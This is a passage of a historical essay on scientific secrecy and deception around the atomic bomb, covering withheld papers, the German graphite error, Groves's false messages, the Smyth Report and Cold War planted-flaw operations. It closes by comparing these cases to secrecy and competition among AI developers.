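American physicists went on publishing, so Szilard approached them individually. He held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, a device that sustains a controlled chain reaction, and persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists to withhold their work, since they needed publications to establish their reputations. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a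 new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

A few weeks later the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission. German physicists read it. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes how the Berkeley paper corrected Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had been considering the wrong element as an explosive. Although the paper had revealed a route to the bomb, the German project did no technical work on plutonium before 1942.

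The protests over McMillan and Abelson's paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a censorship committee. Under the procedure described in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing. He circulated them among the committee's members and told the editors the decision. The scheme was voluntary. Breit offered authors eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit, so they lost less by keeping quiet. He largely kept that promise. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes 18 withheld letters and articles that the *Physical Review*'s editor sent to press in 1946, including the two from early 1941 that reported the discovery of plutonium.

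### The carbon measurement

The most famous withheld result was a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones, but fission releases fast ones. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were graphite and heavy water. Graphite, a form of carbon, was available in large quantities. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, makes up only about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water, and the only large plant producing it was in Norway.

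A nucleus's absorption cross section measures how readily it absorbs neutrons. It is expressed as an area, like the size of a target, and for carbon the convenient unit is the millibarn (10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in the German project, calculated that a carbon reactor could not work if carbon's absorption cross section reached 7.8 millibarns.

| Source of the figure | Date | Absorption by pure carbon (millibarns) |
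|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg, theoretical estimate | 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, Columbia | April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, Heidelberg | January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Repeat of the American measurement, Chicago | 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 2020s | 3.15 |

Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the Columbia figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret, and Fermi did.

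Bothe and Jensen knew nothing of it when they made their own measurement nine months later. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstruct the experiment from the secret reports. Bothe and Jensen built a graphite sphere 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the middle and measured the density of slow neutrons at different distances from it. This gave them the diffusion length L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them. They expected 61 cm and found 36 cm. The absorption cross section follows from

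σₐ = 1 / (3 × N² × σₛ × L²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons. The result was 9.2 millibarns for the graphite as a whole.

Some of that absorption could have come from impurities. To find out how much, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kg of the graphite and tested the 3.3 g of ash. If impurities had caused all the unexpected absorption and had all remained in the ash, a disc of the ash should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7%. They therefore attributed only 1.7 millibarns to impurities and the other 7.5 to carbon itself, and concluded that even very pure carbon would hardly be suitable as a moderator.

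They had made two mistakes. First, they used 4 barns for the scattering cross section, where the modern value is 4.93. Correcting this lowers the figure for the whole graphite from 9.2 to about 7.7 millibarns. Second, they underestimated the boron in the graphite. Boron absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, so about seven boron atoms per million absorbed about 1.4 times as many neutrons as all the carbon. Much of this boron escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, so the ash looked much cleaner than the graphite had been. Bothe had reasoned that anything that survived the far hotter furnace that made the graphite would also survive burning.

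American researchers nearly made the same mistake. In the same month, Fermi found that the ash of one American graphite absorbed less than half as many neutrons as the measured boron content implied. Szilard suspected that boron had escaped when the graphite was burned, but a physicist at the company that had measured the boron dismissed the idea for much the same reason Bothe had. Fermi's earlier figure of 3.0 was probably lucky. Park and colleagues think flaws in the experiment made it so low, and the repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

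The Germans made their own error about carbon, using German graphite. The Americans withheld a result that, if published, would have given Bothe reason to check his own, but they planted no false number, so the case is not the successful deception it is sometimes taken for.

### How much the carbon error mattered

Weart wrote in 1976 that publication of the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In this account, the German project abandoned graphite, a workable moderator, because of a wrong number, and then never obtained enough heavy water. Heisenberg encouraged this version, and in a 1967 interview he blamed Bothe for leaving air between the graphite blocks.

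Recent work by Park and colleagues contradicts him. They calculate that just 1% of air would have raised the graphite's apparent absorption from 7.7 to 17.7 millibarns, far above what Bothe measured. They also argue that the error made little difference, because German graphite was unsuitable anyway. Wilhelm Hanle reported in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result, and by March 1942 he had confirmed the contamination. In its February 1942 review of the project, the German Army acknowledged the boron but still rejected carbon because it considered purer material practically impossible to make.

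American industry could make sufficiently pure graphite. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, a residue of heated coal or oil, and the Americans found an exceptionally pure oil-based coke in Pennsylvania. They gave graphite the highest priority in war production and ran the furnaces hotter and longer. Germany's imports of American oil-based coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke.

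Popp and colleagues agree that heavy water was the right choice for Germany. They call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", but his figure for pure carbon was more than twice the true one. They also say the Army based its choice of heavy water on that measurement, yet they date the choice to May 1940, eight months before the measurement was made. Park and colleagues instead treat the February 1942 review as the decision, which fits the documents better.

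German physicists would still have learned from the American figure in 1940 that the problem was the impurities and not the carbon, and they might have looked harder for a purer source. Joos and Hanle had already found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron, and Joos proposed having a few kilograms made. But the first American reactor used over 350 tonnes of graphite. Secrecy about carbon probably delayed German understanding by a year or so, though it seems unlikely to have kept Germany from building a reactor.

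### What Flerov noticed

The silence about fission alerted a reader the American physicists had not been thinking of. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from them. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, adds that Flerov also saw nobody citing his published discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

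Flerov's inference of secrecy was sound but not certain. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing other war work, and American physicists might have been equally busy with radar. A general shortage of physics papers could therefore have meant either secrecy or a move to other work. The neglect of Flerov's own discovery was better evidence, because other physicists would normally try to repeat the discovery of a new kind of radioactivity. The Americans had also published freely on fission until the middle of 1940, so the silence was a change of habit. Breit's committee passed some papers it considered harmless, but they did not hide the gap from Flerov.

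Flerov's letter told Soviet officials what to look for, based on his reading of the journals. How much it achieved is unclear, as The New York Review of Books notes in a review of a history of the Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 to prodding by Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports on the British and American project. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army released Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

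### Why German physicists missed the same clue

German physicists could see the same gap and had stronger reasons to look for one, but there is little evidence that they drew Flerov's conclusion. The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. The scientists reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief, and Heisenberg suggested at first that the bomb had nothing to do with uranium. Hahn did remark there, too late for it to be of any use, that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. He was slightly wrong about the date, since McMillan and Abelson's paper came out that June.

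Wellerstein finds that the Germans believed they were well ahead of everyone else, and so had little motive to check. A reader who thinks a rival incapable of some piece of work will see nothing odd in the absence of papers about it. But in February 1945 the FBI reported that German intelligence had sent questions to a supposed German agent in America whose radio the FBI controlled. German intelligence asked where the Americans made heavy water and which laboratories handled large quantities of uranium. It did not ask about graphite, although huge graphite reactors were already making plutonium in Washington State.

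Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, writes that German physicists grew more worried about an American bomb, Heisenberg most of all. This is hard to reconcile with the recordings, though the scientists may have suspected they were under surveillance. Heisenberg might also have worried about an American bomb without learning that a large project existed. In either case, nobody has shown that the missing papers caused his worry.

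### What Jones read in the dates

The Germans revealed the state of their fission research when they started publishing again. Reginald Jones, who ran a British unit that assessed enemy science, received German journals through neutral Sweden and Switzerland. According to Watson (2018) in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, Jones noticed in mid-1942 that the journals were printing papers on nuclear fission that ought to have been secret. Dates in the papers showed that the physicists had done the work in 1940 or 1941 but submitted it only between February and April 1942.

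Jones reasoned that somebody had forbidden publication for up to two years and then lifted the ban. He concluded that Germany had been pursuing a bomb, had decided it was not feasible, and was now letting its scientists claim credit for their discoveries.

German documents support Jones on the main point. The Army completed its review on 28 February 1942, decided that the research would not affect the war, and handed the work to the civilian education ministry just as the submissions Jones noticed were beginning. Jones was less accurate about the earlier period. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany had no bomb programme to give up, because it had only ever started a small study of nuclear energy.

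Other delayed papers followed the same pattern. When Bothe published the carbon measurement in 1944, he added a note that he had completed the work in January 1941 and that publication had been delayed "for external reasons".

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working on the British bomb project, followed the German literature in the first years of the war to see what physicists there were working on, and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists a bomb project would have needed, including Heisenberg, Hahn and Bothe. This publication record was stronger evidence than any single paper, because Germany could have faked it only by keeping its best physicists on other research.

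### Suspicion of a German trick, and what answered it

These papers are what someone might have released to make the Allies relax, and Watson writes that many in American intelligence suspected a disinformation campaign to lull them into a false sense of security. It is not clear when they formed this view, since he also says that the British kept their findings from the Americans until the end of 1943. But the Americans had a reason to distrust good news. They believed that the German project was well ahead of theirs until 1944, when, according to Houghton (2013) in *The Principal Uncertainty*, their own intelligence found otherwise.

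Two analysts can reason correctly from the same journals and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Germany would be half as likely to release old fission papers as a trick to hide a live bomb project as it would be to release them if it had no project. A British analyst who starts at 50% would lower the probability of a live project to 33%, while an American who starts at 80% would lower it only to 67%.

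In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote to a security officer about a new German paper by two of Heisenberg's co-workers. Taken at face value, the paper implied that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that it might show "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance" of a point decisive for the American programme. The paper was a secret report from January 1942 that the Germans had released and printed unchanged, so the ignorance was real. Around late 1941 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British project, had similarly noted that a German paper on separating isotopes might be a "blind", although he thought it had little practical value in any case.

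A German table of nuclear data published in 1942 shows how misleading a single item could be. It listed carbon's neutron absorption as 3 millibarns and credited the figure to Bothe, who had measured more than twice that. The compiler had apparently copied Heisenberg's theoretical value by mistake. An Allied physicist who trusted the table would have thought the Germans knew graphite could work as a reactor moderator.

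Besides the journals, the British had reports from informants. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist in Berlin who spied for them, learned at a gathering of physicists in early June 1942 that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb. The gathering came just after leading physicists had met officially with the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Rosbaud passed the information on through the Norwegian resistance. That summer, three German physicists visiting the Norwegian heavy-water plant told the resistance the same thing. These reports did not rule out a deception, because Germany could have misled Rosbaud and sent the three visitors to lie.

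Shipments of heavy water were harder to fake. A senior Norwegian at the plant reported that by the summer of 1942 it was shipping to only two addresses, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. A bomb project would have needed far more heavy water than laboratories use, and probably a large central site to receive it, so deliveries to laboratories were reassuring. Two years earlier, the Americans had been alarmed partly by news that part of a Kaiser Wilhelm institute had been set aside for uranium research.

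If such small, scattered deliveries were a tenth as likely with an active German bomb project as without one, the American analyst's estimate would fall from 67% to 17%, and the British analyst's from 33% to about 5%. In 1943, decoded German radio messages also gave the British details of rockets, submarines and new aircraft, but nothing about atomic weapons.

The Allies would probably still have decided to build the bomb if they had shared all this, though Watson argues that they might not have. Popp and colleagues point out that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated the German publications as proof, and by 1944 the American project had too much momentum to stop. The Americans also had good reason to take deception seriously, since General Leslie Groves, who ran their project, approved a false message to Berlin that year.

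## False messages about the American bomb project, and how far AI is comparable

Groves's false message to Berlin is the best-documented attempt to mislead Germany about the American bomb. German agents had come to the United States through Portugal. The Americans caught them as soon as they arrived, and could then send reports to Germany in the agents' names. *Heisenberg’s Dresden story* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces a note that Groves later wrote about the episode, in connection with a committee meeting on 21 June 1944.

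Groves's security officers wanted to report that the Americans were doing no atomic work at all. Their message would have said that checks in various places had found all the likely scientists busy with other work, which Groves remembered as radar. Groves overruled them and framed the messages himself. His version admitted to some work, but made it sound small and placed it at certain universities under people who had nothing to do with the project. He wanted Berlin to believe that the Americans had only a university project that would never produce a weapon.

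### Why Groves did not deny everything

Groves's biographer Robert Norris, commenting on an article by Wellerstein, explains that Groves expected the Germans to believe in a minimal American effort more readily than in none. German physicists had several reasons to doubt a flat denial. Until 1940 Hahn's American collaborators had sent him scientific material that showed their interest in fission, and that year an acquaintance wrote to Weizsäcker about his own work separating isotopes with General Electric. Heisenberg also had an informant in Switzerland who once told him that the Americans had just built a heavy-water plant (they built several). The first two reports were consistent with Groves's story of a small academic programme, but the heavy-water plant fitted it less well.

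Wellerstein doubts that the story was as clever as Groves thought. German physicists knew that Fermi, Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and John Wheeler were in America. If an agent reported that only unknown people were working on fission, a German physicist might well have asked what the famous ones were doing.

The security officers' version said the scientists were doing other work, which would have explained why the leading physicists' names were missing. Groves could have combined the two stories and said that a few minor academics were studying fission because the leading physicists were busy with radar. But the missing names would have mattered only if someone who knew the field read the message. German intelligence shared little with German scientists, and an intelligence officer who had never heard of Fermi would not have noticed that his name was missing.

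### The Dresden rumour

Wellerstein describes no German reaction to Groves's messages, unless a rumour about Dresden was one. In the summer of 1944 somebody in the German government asked Heisenberg whether the Americans could already have an atomic bomb, because they had supposedly threatened to drop one on Dresden unless Germany sued for peace. Heisenberg told the story several times, and the details changed:

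| Version | Who was involved | Heisenberg's answer, as he remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Farm Hall, 1945, first telling | A Foreign Office official told him of the threat | A firm "No" |
| Farm Hall, 1945, later telling | A senior SS official asked him in July 1944 | "Absolutely possible" |
| Letter published in 1964 | An aide to Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, asked him, probably in early July 1944 | Extremely unlikely but not impossible |

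Some of the differences may come from how the Farm Hall transcripts were made. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the listeners transcribed only the parts they thought important and then reused the recording discs, and most of the text survives only in English translation. Heisenberg also had a reason to change his answer, because by the second telling he had accepted that the Hiroshima bomb was real, and a firm "No" had become embarrassing.

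No such bomb existed in 1944, and the official historian of the US Atomic Energy Commission later said he could not believe that the government had made the threat. Wellerstein wonders whether the rumour began as Groves's message. The last version of the story traces the threat to the German representatives in Lisbon, and Groves's agents had also come through Portugal. Somebody might have garbled a report of a small American programme into one of a nearly ready bomb.

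This is conjecture, and Wellerstein calls the evidence scant. Lisbon was full of spies from both sides, and nothing in Groves's note explains why the rumour named Dresden. The timing is also tight. If Groves wrote the messages only after the meeting on 21 June, they had about two weeks to get to Germany, become garbled and reach Heisenberg.

Whatever its source, the rumour did the Americans no harm. Heisenberg told Göring's aide that a bomb would take an enormous industrial effort, which he could not imagine the Americans had already made. In fact they were well into it. Wellerstein suggests that the exaggerated story served the Americans at least as well as Groves's modest one, because Heisenberg dismissed it as nonsense. But a less confident expert might have asked German intelligence to look for the factories.

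### A strange item in a German journal

In August 1944 a German physics magazine, *Physikalische Blätter*, printed an anonymous item headed "Another Utopia". It cited a German news service, which cited a Stockholm newspaper, which cited London. The item said that American scientists were working on a uranium bomb, and that five kilograms would leave a crater a kilometre deep and 40 kilometres in radius and smash every building within a circle of 150 kilometres.

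The item had the right country and material, but its numbers were absurd. Wellerstein calculates that five kilograms of uranium, if every nucleus split, would release energy equal to about 85,000 tonnes of explosive. The damage the item described would take well over 100 million tonnes. He groups the item with the fantastic rumours about atomic energy that were common even before the discovery of fission. The magazine tried to trace the source in 1964 but failed. Hahn told the magazine he had known nothing of the item, and Heisenberg could not remember it.

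Nothing suggests that the Allies planted the item, and it was a news report rather than a research paper. The known wartime deceptions about the American bomb used agents and rumours, which had advantages over journals. A false paper would have needed a real physicist to sign it, and American physicists outside the project would have read it and perhaps wasted months on it. An agent's message went only to the enemy, and the Americans could adjust the next one based on the reply.

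### What Germany gave away by asking

Replies were valuable in themselves, because a question can reveal what the person asking does not know. On 9 February 1945 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, passed on German questions about heavy water and uranium that had reached a radio station the bureau controlled. The Germans asked how the Americans made heavy water, whether there had been accidents in the uranium laboratories, how the staff protected themselves against neutrons, and what covered the uranium rods, tubes and plates.

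Wellerstein points out that these are things one would need to know to build a reactor, and that anyone looking for a secret bomb project would ask about other matters, such as uranium enrichment. He thinks the questions are perhaps the best sign of how little the Germans knew. He also wonders whether Walther Gerlach, who administered the German project, prompted them. In February 1945 Rosbaud reportedly asked Gerlach whether Allied scientists might know as much as the Germans or more. But Hoover wrote on the ninth, so the question would have had to get from Gerlach to an FBI radio operator in about a week.

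Three years earlier, German questions had given the Americans a badly wrong impression. The National Park Service's *National Register of Historic Places Registration Form* (2018) describes an FBI radio station at Wading River, on Long Island, that transmitted in the name of Jorge Mosquera, an Argentine businessman. German military intelligence had pressured Mosquera into spying, and he had gone to the Americans. His German handler had told him to find out about American experiments in "shattering atoms". The station first broadcast on 28 January 1942, and within days the Germans also asked about uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily.

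That spring James Conant, a leader of American wartime science, reviewed the evidence for a German bomb. He had British reports about heavy water and news that the German army had taken over a research institute, but he thought the intercepted instructions to German spies were the best evidence. In June Roosevelt approved production of an American bomb. The Park Service's form describes the station's information as critical to that decision. This seems too strong, since the form's claim that Conant meant Mosquera's instructions is only an inference, and Conant had other evidence too.

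The German army had decided in February 1942 that nuclear research would not affect the war. Its intelligence service sincerely wanted to learn about American work, but Conant took its inquiries as a sign of a serious German programme. The Germans had unintentionally made themselves look more advanced than they were.

### The trouble with a controlled spy

False messages took a lot of work to produce. The *FBI File Series on Helmuth (Hellmuth) Siegfried Goldschmidt* (2022) reproduces documents about a double agent who was supposedly in Washington but never left England. An FBI operator learned to imitate his Morse style from recordings, and the bureau altered a transmitter to sound like a spy's. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had to clear the military content.

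In December 1944 the false Goldschmidt offered Hamburg details of Allied armies that had already appeared in the *Washington Post*. The Joint Chiefs had approved the material but withdrew permission after a German offensive, so Goldschmidt could not send it. Hamburg then began to behave oddly on the air. By early February 1945 the FBI agent in charge thought the Germans were testing Goldschmidt, and feared that they might now be controlling the case. Goldschmidt's file shows how a deception can run into trouble when the deceiver stops supplying true information, though nothing connects him with Groves's messages.

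Accounts differ on how much false information about the atomic bomb the FBI sent. FBI Studies (2013), announcing a history by Raymond Batvinis, says the bureau's double agents passed on false information about the bomb. David Alan Johnson, a popular historian of the war, says the FBI sent no atomic news, "not even misleading reports", in the name of Walter Koehler, a Dutchman whom the Germans had sent to learn about the bomb. Both may be right, because the FBI ran several double agents.

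Johnson adds that Koehler was loyal to Germany throughout, and that his handlers in Hamburg knew the FBI was writing his messages. He relies on the writer Ladislas Farago, who found more than twice as many messages from Koehler in the German files as the FBI said it had sent. But the Park Service's form describes Koehler's messages as a successful part of the deception before the Normandy landings.

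If Johnson is right, sending a story like Groves's through Koehler's station would have been dangerous. A reader who knows that the enemy writes an agent's messages can ask what the enemy wants him to believe, so a report that the programme was small and academic would have been evidence that it was large.

### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Americans released the Smyth Report, their official account of the project. Princeton University Press republished it in September, and the 60,000 copies sold out on the first day. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calls it an intelligence operation meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. In Graham's view, the physics was relatively simple compared with the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which the physicist Henry Smyth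 largely left out. Readers therefore concluded, as many people still do, that a handful of physicists had built the bomb.

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, disagrees in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* (Princeton Alumni Weekly). He argues that the information in the report was accurate, and that its purpose was to show journalists and former project staff where secrecy began. Groves wrote in the preface that the report contained all the pertinent scientific information that national security allowed, and he warned of severe penalties for disclosing more. Readers could therefore see from the preface that the book withheld information, although Graham thinks that few, if any, noticed.

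The Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, found the Smyth report useful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on the historian Michael Gordin, says the Soviets used it as a guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. These uses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the report hid the importance of engineering from them. Even its omissions helped, because a method that Smyth did not mention had probably failed. Groves had concentrated on protecting the most technical secrets, while his critics worried that a general outline would save the Soviets time. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong.

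Outsiders could also fill in some of the gaps. One reader who responded to Graham recalled that his father had belonged to a group at the University of Pennsylvania that worked out the physics behind the report, though none of them had worked on the bomb. In 1946 they submitted a book that discussed implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's method of squeezing plutonium with explosives, and they dropped the passage only after others persuaded them to.

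Graham is probably right that the report distorted the public's idea of who built the bomb. There is much less evidence that it misled anyone trying to build one. Smyth withheld a great deal but said so in a notice at the front, so a rival who read it would know to look elsewhere for the rest.

The Soviets relied on their spies, two of whom, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, gave them the implosion design. The two accounts matched, which reassured the Soviets that the design was not an FBI fake. This mattered a great deal to the leaders of the Soviet project, who had reason to expect execution if the first test failed.

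A match between two sources is stronger evidence the more independent the sources are. Suppose the Soviets thought each spy had a one-in-five chance of passing on FBI fakes. If the two risks were independent, the chance that both spies were doing so was one in 25. But if the FBI would have controlled either both spies or neither, the chance was still one in five, and the second copy of the design did not make the first more credible.

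### What carries over to AI

An early reactor depended on a few physical quantities, such as how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and not many laboratories could measure them. A false figure for one of these could have delayed a rival by years. AI research seems to have fewer facts of this kind, and a competent group can test many published methods on a small model with its own chips. Results that appear only in very large models are an exception. Checking one may cost as much as training such a model, so a smaller laboratory cannot confirm the result, and ignoring it is risky because it may be true.

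*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a spy can easily pass on a bomb design because it is an abstract idea, but that stolen ideas about algorithms are less useful if AI progresses mainly through larger models and more computing power. By the same reasoning, false ideas about algorithms should also do less harm. The essay adds that much of what separates good AI researchers from average ones is "taste", an unwritten sense of which problems are worth attempting, and that spies cannot easily steal it. A group without much taste has to rely on the leaders' papers to choose what to work on, so a misleading paper may harm it more than it would harm a close competitor.

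Germany did not discover the American bomb project from its large facilities. German intelligence seems never to have understood what the Americans had built in Washington State, and it had no satellites. Data centres are harder to hide from a modern government, if only because they use so much electricity. The FBI worried about electricity use even at a radio station in a country house at Wading River, where it ran a Buick engine in the basement so that the power company would not question the bill. But a rival that finds a data centre learns only roughly how much computing its owner can do, and very little about how good the resulting model is.

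The nuclear comparison is weakest on detection. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft fitted with air filters collected radioactive particles from the explosion. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence, and that nothing like those filters is likely to reveal the first superintelligent AI. A laboratory could pass an important threshold without any outside sign, and might not immediately recognise that it had done so.

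Groves could understate the whole bomb project because outsiders had no way to test a bomb themselves. Anyone can test an AI model once its developer releases it, so an AI company can convincingly understate only what it keeps internal. Some internal models also produce work that outsiders can check without access to the model, such as the recent mathematical proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI. These proofs are a little like a bomb test because they show that a capability exists, but the company decides whether and when to reveal them.

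AI researchers move about far more freely than the Manhattan Project's scientists, whom the Modern War Institute describes as living in "monastic, state-imposed isolation". Many recent advances in AI have built on openly released models, and researchers change employers often and usually have public careers. A false story about who is working on what, like the one Groves sent, would therefore be easier to expose. Leaks for money may also be more likely. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that the atomic spies acted mostly out of ideology, but that AI development happens mainly in private companies, where financial motives are stronger and the penalties for spying are lower.

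The Manhattan Project's existence was secret, although the official history recorded more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Atom Bomb Espionage*. Leading AI companies advertise their existence to customers and investors, so they cannot issue the flat denial that Groves's security officers wanted. They can follow Groves's own approach by admitting that they are working on a problem and making the work sound minor. They can also say nothing about their methods, because such silence is now so common that it would not alert a reader like Flerov.

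A secret government project would be closer to the wartime case. If a state moved its best-known AI researchers into one, rivals could notice that the researchers no longer published or changed jobs. Like Groves, the state would then have to explain where they had gone, and a story about a small university group would not be enough.

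## Cold War technical deceptions and their unintended effects

During the Cold War, American agencies several times fed a rival false technical information, including designs with hidden flaws, a line of research that led nowhere, and reports of a weapons programme that didn't exist. Groves had wanted Berlin to lose interest, but some of the later operations were more ambitious because they worked only if the rival's scientists acted on what they received. Like Groves, the agencies used secret channels instead of journals.

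### Filling the KGB's shopping list

The best-known case began in 1970, when the Soviet Union set up Directorate T, a unit of its security service, the KGB, to collect Western science and technology. The unit's officers abroad, known as Line X, became more important after 1974, when President Nixon approved rules that kept the most powerful American computers out of Communist countries. Weiss (1996) recounts in *Duping the Soviets* that Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, spied for French intelligence under the name Farewell and supplied 4,000 documents about the thefts. France told the Americans about him in 1981. The documents showed which technology Line X still wanted to steal, and that it had already met two-thirds to three-quarters of its targets.

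In January 1982 Weiss, a National Security Council staff member, proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States use the list to supply the missing items itself, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. By his account, the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon did this with help from American companies. Altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence.

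The KGB had little reason to suspect these items because it had chosen them. Unsolicited items make people wonder who sent them, but a Line X officer who finally obtained something on the list would probably have credited his own persistence.

Weiss believed that the scheme would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. He may have been right. Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine stolen design saves a factory $1 million and a flawed one costs it $9 million. If the factory can't tell them apart, stolen designs stop being worth using once one in ten is flawed, so it loses the benefit of the good ones too. Testing would weaken this effect, and Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, later said that the Soviets checked their secret purchases thoroughly. A flaw that appears only after months of use might still get through.

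Weiss says that the programme had great success and that the Soviets never detected it. He was well placed to know, but he was also judging his own idea. On this point his notes cite a book about Reagan's strategy and a conversation with a head of NASA, but no Soviet records. He also describes Soviet industry as having poor quality control and badly organised plants. A turbine breakdown in such a plant would have surprised nobody, which would have protected the deception but leaves historians with no easy way to separate sabotage from ordinary failure.

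Vetrov's fate also casts doubt on the claim that nobody noticed. He killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park at about the time Weiss met Casey, and investigators discovered his spying. The Soviets executed him in 1983. By then they knew the West had read the list, so they had reason to suspect anything on it that had since become easy to get.

Using Vetrov's documents openly did more certain damage to Line X. Casey's deputy briefed NATO governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe. In 1985, after the story surfaced in France, President Mitterrand suspected that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share what it learned, and dismissed the head of French intelligence. Weiss says that Mitterrand was mistaken, so suspicion of a trick had discredited a genuine source.

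### The disputed pipeline explosion

Many retellings of the Farewell case include a huge explosion in Siberia that Weiss does not mention. The story comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had also worked at the National Security Council. Reed wrote that the CIA let the KGB steal pipeline software with a hidden fault, and that in the summer of 1982 the software raised the pressure in a gas pipeline until it blew up.

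Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region where the explosion would have happened, calls this "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembers one gas explosion there that year, near Tobolsk in April. A government commission blamed the builders, who had laid the pipe without a bend to absorb temperature changes or weights to hold it down in the marsh. The pipe floated up and expanded on a warm day, then shrank and snapped at night. Nobody was hurt, and repairs took a day. The pipeline did not supply Western Europe, although Reed said the CIA wanted to cut off gas supplies there.

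Pchelintsev had a reason to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. But his account gives a place, a month and a cause, and the timing supports it. If the April fire is the explosion in Reed's story, the CIA had about three months after Weiss's meeting with Casey to alter the software, get the KGB to steal it, and wait for Soviet engineers to install it. In 2013 Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* announced requests for government documents about the episode. Until records turn up, the explosion is poor evidence of what planted flaws can do.

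### Whether the recipient can repair the flaw

A flawed design has to be good enough to interest a competent engineer, so that engineer may be able to fix it. The CIA had this problem with Operation Merlin, an attempt to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Starting in 1997, the agency prepared plans for one component of a nuclear weapon, which a Russian engineer living in America, code-named Merlin, would offer to Iran. Specialists at an American national laboratory based the plans on a genuine Russian design and added flaws.

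The evidence on how hard these flaws were to find is unusually good because it comes from testimony and documents at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of revealing the operation to the journalist James Risen. According to Courthouse News, one of the laboratory's engineers testified that a team of highly trained American nuclear engineers found only about 25% of the flaws. He concluded that Iranian scientists could never make a working weapon from the plans.

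However, the share of flaws found is a poor measure of how well a design resists repair. emptywheel's *Merlin* quotes a CIA cable according to which the same team fixed some of the flaws and had a laboratory version of the component working after three months. A laboratory version is far from a usable weapon, but the team built it with most of the flaws still undiscovered.

It is unclear whether the test team was more likely than Iran to find the flaws. The team was looking for them, while an Iranian engineer might have trusted the plans. But the CIA chose a Russian design partly because Iran was recruiting unemployed Russian weapons scientists, and the laboratory assumed that some of them would help Iran. Both Russians who worked with the CIA on the plans raised questions about them. Merlin noticed missing parts and said, "This won't work." The CIA told him that the gaps were deliberate,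 to give Iran a reason to come back to him and pay for more.

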